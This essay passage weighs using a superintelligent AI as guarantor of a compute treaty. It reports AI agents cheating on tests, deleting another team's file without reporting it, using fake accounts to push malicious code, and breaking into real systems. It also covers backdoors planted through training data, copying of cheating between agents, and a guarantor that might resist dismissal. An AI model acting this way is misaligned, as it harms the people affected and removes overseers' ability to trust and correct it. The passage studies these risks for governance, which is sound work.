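The economic model in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more hopeful. It assumes a superintelligence that wants resources and cares nothing for people. In this model, several things might still restrain the system, though each leaves people worse off than the one before. People might be able to punish it. If they cannot, they might be able to move to a rival system that takes less from them. If there is no rival, a patient system will still leave people enough to keep producing. Even a system with no long-term stake in people might pay them in advance, because it cannot steal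 goods they have not yet made.

A guarantor that suppressed every rival would remove the second protection, the chance to move. The third, the guarantor's own interest in keeping people productive, offers little reassurance. Suppose people produce 100 points if the guarantor takes nothing, and one point less for each percentage point of output that it takes. It gets the most by taking half, which cuts output to 50 and leaves 25 for the guarantor and 25 for the people. They survive, but no state would sign a treaty for this result. The restraint also depends on the system needing what people make, and a superintelligence with its own mines and factories might not.

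### Belgium and Cyprus

States have acted as guarantors before, and their records show how they used their discretion. In 1839, treaties signed in London made Belgium an "independent and perpetually neutral" state under the guarantee of Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia. The treaties didn't specify whether each power had to act on its own to defend Belgium or only when the others did too. This mattered because the most likely invaders were guarantors themselves.

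When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the British government signed new treaties with both instead of relying on the old guarantee. It promised to help each defend Belgium against the other. Prime Minister William Gladstone told Parliament he could not accept that a guarantee bound every party to it regardless of that party's position at the time.

On 29 July 1914 the British cabinet discussed what it would do if Germany marched through Belgium, and decided that the matter would be "rather one of policy than of legal obligation". Germany had inherited Prussia's promise, but six days later it invaded, and Britain declared war. Historians still argue about how much the guarantee influenced Britain's decision, and how much Britain was acting to support France and keep Germany away from the Channel.

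Cyprus shows the opposite danger. When the island became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty guaranteeing its independence and the basic articles of its constitution, which divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. If someone breached the treaty, the three were to consult. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to take action with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created.

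On 15 July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Greece overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey asked Britain to act jointly, but Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Within days the Greek military government had fallen and the man it had installed in Cyprus had resigned. In August, after peace talks broke down, Turkey attacked again and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain.

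Turkey interprets "action" to include military force, since little else could have reversed a coup. Greek Cypriots reply that the UN Charter forbids such force and overrides any treaty that allows it. Many people who accept Turkey's first landing reject its August offensive, because dividing the island could not restore the 1960 constitution. Turkey's defenders point out that the constitution had already broken down in 1963, when fighting began and Turkish Cypriots lost their part in the government.

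Walter's evidence suggests that outside guarantees often help parties keep a peace. But Britain treated its duty to Belgium as a choice, and Turkey used a narrow permission to get something the treaty did not offer. Both governments had their own interests, unrelated to the treaty texts.

An AI guarantor might do better here, because it need not have a coastline to protect or kin on the island. If its only aim had been to uphold the 1960 treaty, it would have had no reason to keep a third of Cyprus. This is an advantage only if the parties can check that the AI has no interests of its own. It would also still have had to decide what "action" meant in the treaty, and whether to restore a constitution that had stopped working eleven years earlier.

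### Building it together

Two rivals could make a guarantor that neither controls by building it together. They could agree on the code and data, jointly choose the random numbers for the training run, and each run the training on its own machines. At intervals they would compare fingerprints of the two results. If the fingerprints matched, neither side could have substituted a different calculation.

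A party to the agreement could tamper with the enforcer's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a model does. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models. A state might use a similar backdoor to make the enforcer clear that state of any breach whenever an inspection report contained a particular phrase.

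Testing may never find such a trigger. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the trainer of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Each side would therefore need to inspect everything used in training, and the data for a large model can contain trillions of words.

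Once the guarantor exists, the states can hold its weights in shared custody, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. They encrypt the weights and split the key. To require two states to recover the key, they let it be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and give each state a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single state learns nothing about the key, but any two states can combine their points to find the line and read off the key. To require seven states out of ten, they use a curve that takes seven points to determine.

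Shared custody stops any one state from secretly copying or altering the stored guarantor. It protects the guarantor less while it is running, because it has to be unlocked to work and so depends on sealed hardware. Shared custody also doesn't help anyone predict what the guarantor will do.

Rival developers have already accepted a common inspector. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. But when METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information that could help other developers catch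 up.

A rival that reads that assessment has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence. If both sides build the guarantor together, they avoid this problem because each knows how it was made. However, each then has to show the other its best training methods, which Anthropic wanted to avoid. If they use only methods that neither minds sharing, the guarantor may be weaker than the systems it has to control.

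### What developers could check in 2026

Custody and joint training protect a model from tampering, but the parties also need to know what the model is trying to do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. Misalignment means that a model's aims differ from those its developers intended. The company considered severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, but said it could be wrong if models were hiding abilities, if their behaviour changed suddenly as they grew, or if they recognised tests more often than it believed.

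Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a rise in risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

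A guarantor's safety cannot come from weakness. If it can overpower great powers, the parties have to rely on safeguards and training, which gave the reviewers less confidence.

Events in the summer of 2026 showed why they were cautious. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the company and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have noticed they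 were being tested.

Even a developer with full records can miss misconduct for months. In July, Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked some transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth case, dating from the previous January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases someone had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the cases are stronger evidence of carelessness than of hostile aims.

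Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company launched in December, measures cheating more directly. It gave agents built on 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A guarantor would be doing much the same thing if it deleted a legal model to bring a state back under its cap.

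The best of these figures show that developers can make cheating rare, but the rate depends heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges and found that 37.1 per cent of their successes involved cheating, although two earlier audits had found 0.3 and 3.4 per cent on such tasks. Forbidding the models to cheat, and warning that cheats would fail, cut their tendency to cheat from 33 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Some then cheated by probing the machinery of the test instead of searching the web for answers. The proposal relies on a system that follows a text, and some of these models disobeyed even a short and very clear one.

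### What a passed test would show

If a candidate enforcer completes 3,000 independent test runs without cheating, its builders can be 95 per cent confident that it cheats in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of that kind. They learn much less about how it would act in situations that no test can reproduce, such as being dismissed while it controls most of the world's chips.

The test result is even weaker evidence if the system behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Suppose the ten states think there is a one-in-ten chance that the candidate has aims of its own. If their tests would expose nine out of ten such systems, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the system can usually tell a test from real work, so that the tests would expose only one in 20, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5 per cent. A superintelligence would presumably be better at spotting tests than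 Claude Mythos 5 or its successors.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score may show only that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Tests of today's models therefore cannot yet show that a much stronger system is fit to be the enforcer, but they can rule out some candidates, since a system that cheats on small tasks should not be in charge of treaties.

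### Overseeing a system that people cannot follow

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that people would struggle to hold the guarantor to account even if its builders got its aims right. Rost considers a superintelligence with a limited role under a constitution, such as checking that states comply with treaties, and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. In this scenario, human institutions can override it and must regularly renew its authority.

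Rost compares overseeing the enforcer with overseeing a central bank. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but a legislature can still question the bank's governor and later appoint someone else. Each check can work when another fails. With a superintelligence, every check depends on whether the overseers can judge its work, so the checks tend to fail together. Suppose each of three checks misses one abuse in five. If the checks are independent, fewer than one abuse in 100 gets past all three, but if they all depend on the same understanding, as many as one in five may.

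Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Research on the inner workings of models may solve the first problem. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to the second, because theorists have always assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly similar minds.

The guarantor's narrow job weakens this argument, though, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If the guarantor reports that a data centre used 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, engineers can add up the chips' signed records themselves. Rost suggests limiting such a system to matters where people can judge the results, and a compute cap is a good candidate. Accountability is weakest where the guarantor has to make a policy judgment, because it is much harder to check whether it weighed the harm to a hospital correctly or chose the right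 reading of an unclear term.

The guarantor's narrow role may expand over time. Rost describes three ways this could happen: legislatures that see a system perform well might vote to give it more work, it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and have this approved afterwards, or it might expand because its boundaries are vague. The ten states might freely ask the guarantor to propose a payment, then to set the cap during an emergency, then to settle disputes over what counts as training, and after ten years it could be governing them with their full consent.

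One remedy is to have several systems watch one another. Rost thinks this might prevent a single failure from making the whole arrangement fail. The evidence on today's agents is discouraging. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

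If the guarantors on a panel shared their records, they might therefore all develop the same faults. Different developers could build the members and keep them separate until each had reached its own verdict. Faults would then spread less easily, but members would also be less able to catch each other's mistakes before those mistakes caused harm.

Defenders of an AI enforcer can repeat their earlier reply that it only has to be better than the alternative. If an unrestrained race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, an enforcer with a 10 per cent chance of causing one would halve the risk. States accept imperfect courts and allies for the same reason.

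This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but whether it justifies building a guarantor depends on the alternative. If inspectors, reporting chips and the threat of retaliation could cut the risk to 8 per cent without a guarantor, building one would increase the risk. States could also repair a failed inspection scheme, while a guarantor that went wrong might prevent them from trying anything else. That is a reason to start with the weaker designs, unless a race is so close to disaster that those designs would come too late.

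### Who may correct or dismiss it

Any real guarantor will have faults, so someone needs the power to change it. But the same method that fixes an error in how it counts operations can also make it overlook one state's data centres. Forethought points out that a project's governing board would probably have final authority over its AI's constitution, the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and would decide what it means where it is unclear. Whoever had that authority over the guarantor would in practice control the treaty.

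The ten states can share the power to change the guarantor by having its hardware accept only changes that enough of them have signed. The guarantor also has to let them use that power. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost sees three ways a superintelligence might be made to cooperate: it might want to accept correction, its hardware might make resistance impossible, or it might be too weak to resist. A guarantor too weak to resist the states could not enforce the treaty against all of them, and nobody has demonstrated either of the other two ways in a system strong enough to do so. Rost leaves open whether a capable system might reason its way to accepting correction.

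Even if the guarantor is perfectly obedient, the agreement must specify who may dismiss it. If any state could do so alone, a state that planned to break the cap would dismiss the guarantor first, making the guarantee worthless. If dismissal needed all ten votes, one state that benefited from a faulty guarantor could keep it in place.

A threshold between these extremes can fail in both ways. Suppose dismissal takes seven votes. One large state would gain 1,000 points from a free race, and each small state would lose 100 if the treaty collapsed. The large state could pay six small states 110 points each in advance. Each small state it paid would come out 10 points ahead, and the large state would keep 340. If the rule also required the votes of both large states, the other large state could block the dismissal. But if the guarantor secretly favoured one large state, that state could then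 veto its dismissal even if the other nine voted for it.

The states can do more by changing what happens after a dismissal. If removing the guarantor frees everyone to race, every state that wants to race has a reason to remove it. They could agree instead that all large training runs stop until a new guarantor is in place, and enforce this with chips that lock when their licences expire. A state that wanted to cheat would then gain nothing from dismissing the guarantor unless it had hidden chips. States that had honestly lost confidence in the guarantor could remove it without starting a race, although every state would lose training time during the pause.

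With that default, the power to dismiss the guarantor need not undo the guarantee. A fixed term would strengthen that power further, because the states would not have to organise against the guarantor to end its authority. Forethought recommends interim arrangements with a set date for renegotiation, as governments once used for the satellite organisation Intelsat. The ten states might have the guarantor's mandate lapse every five years unless seven of them renewed it.

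The states could also practise switching the guarantor off for a day each year, while inspectors and a simpler system watched the data centres. A drill would show that the switch worked and that the states knew how to manage without the guarantor. It would be poor evidence of what the guarantor would do if it calculated that the states were about to dismiss it and that this would be a terrible mistake.
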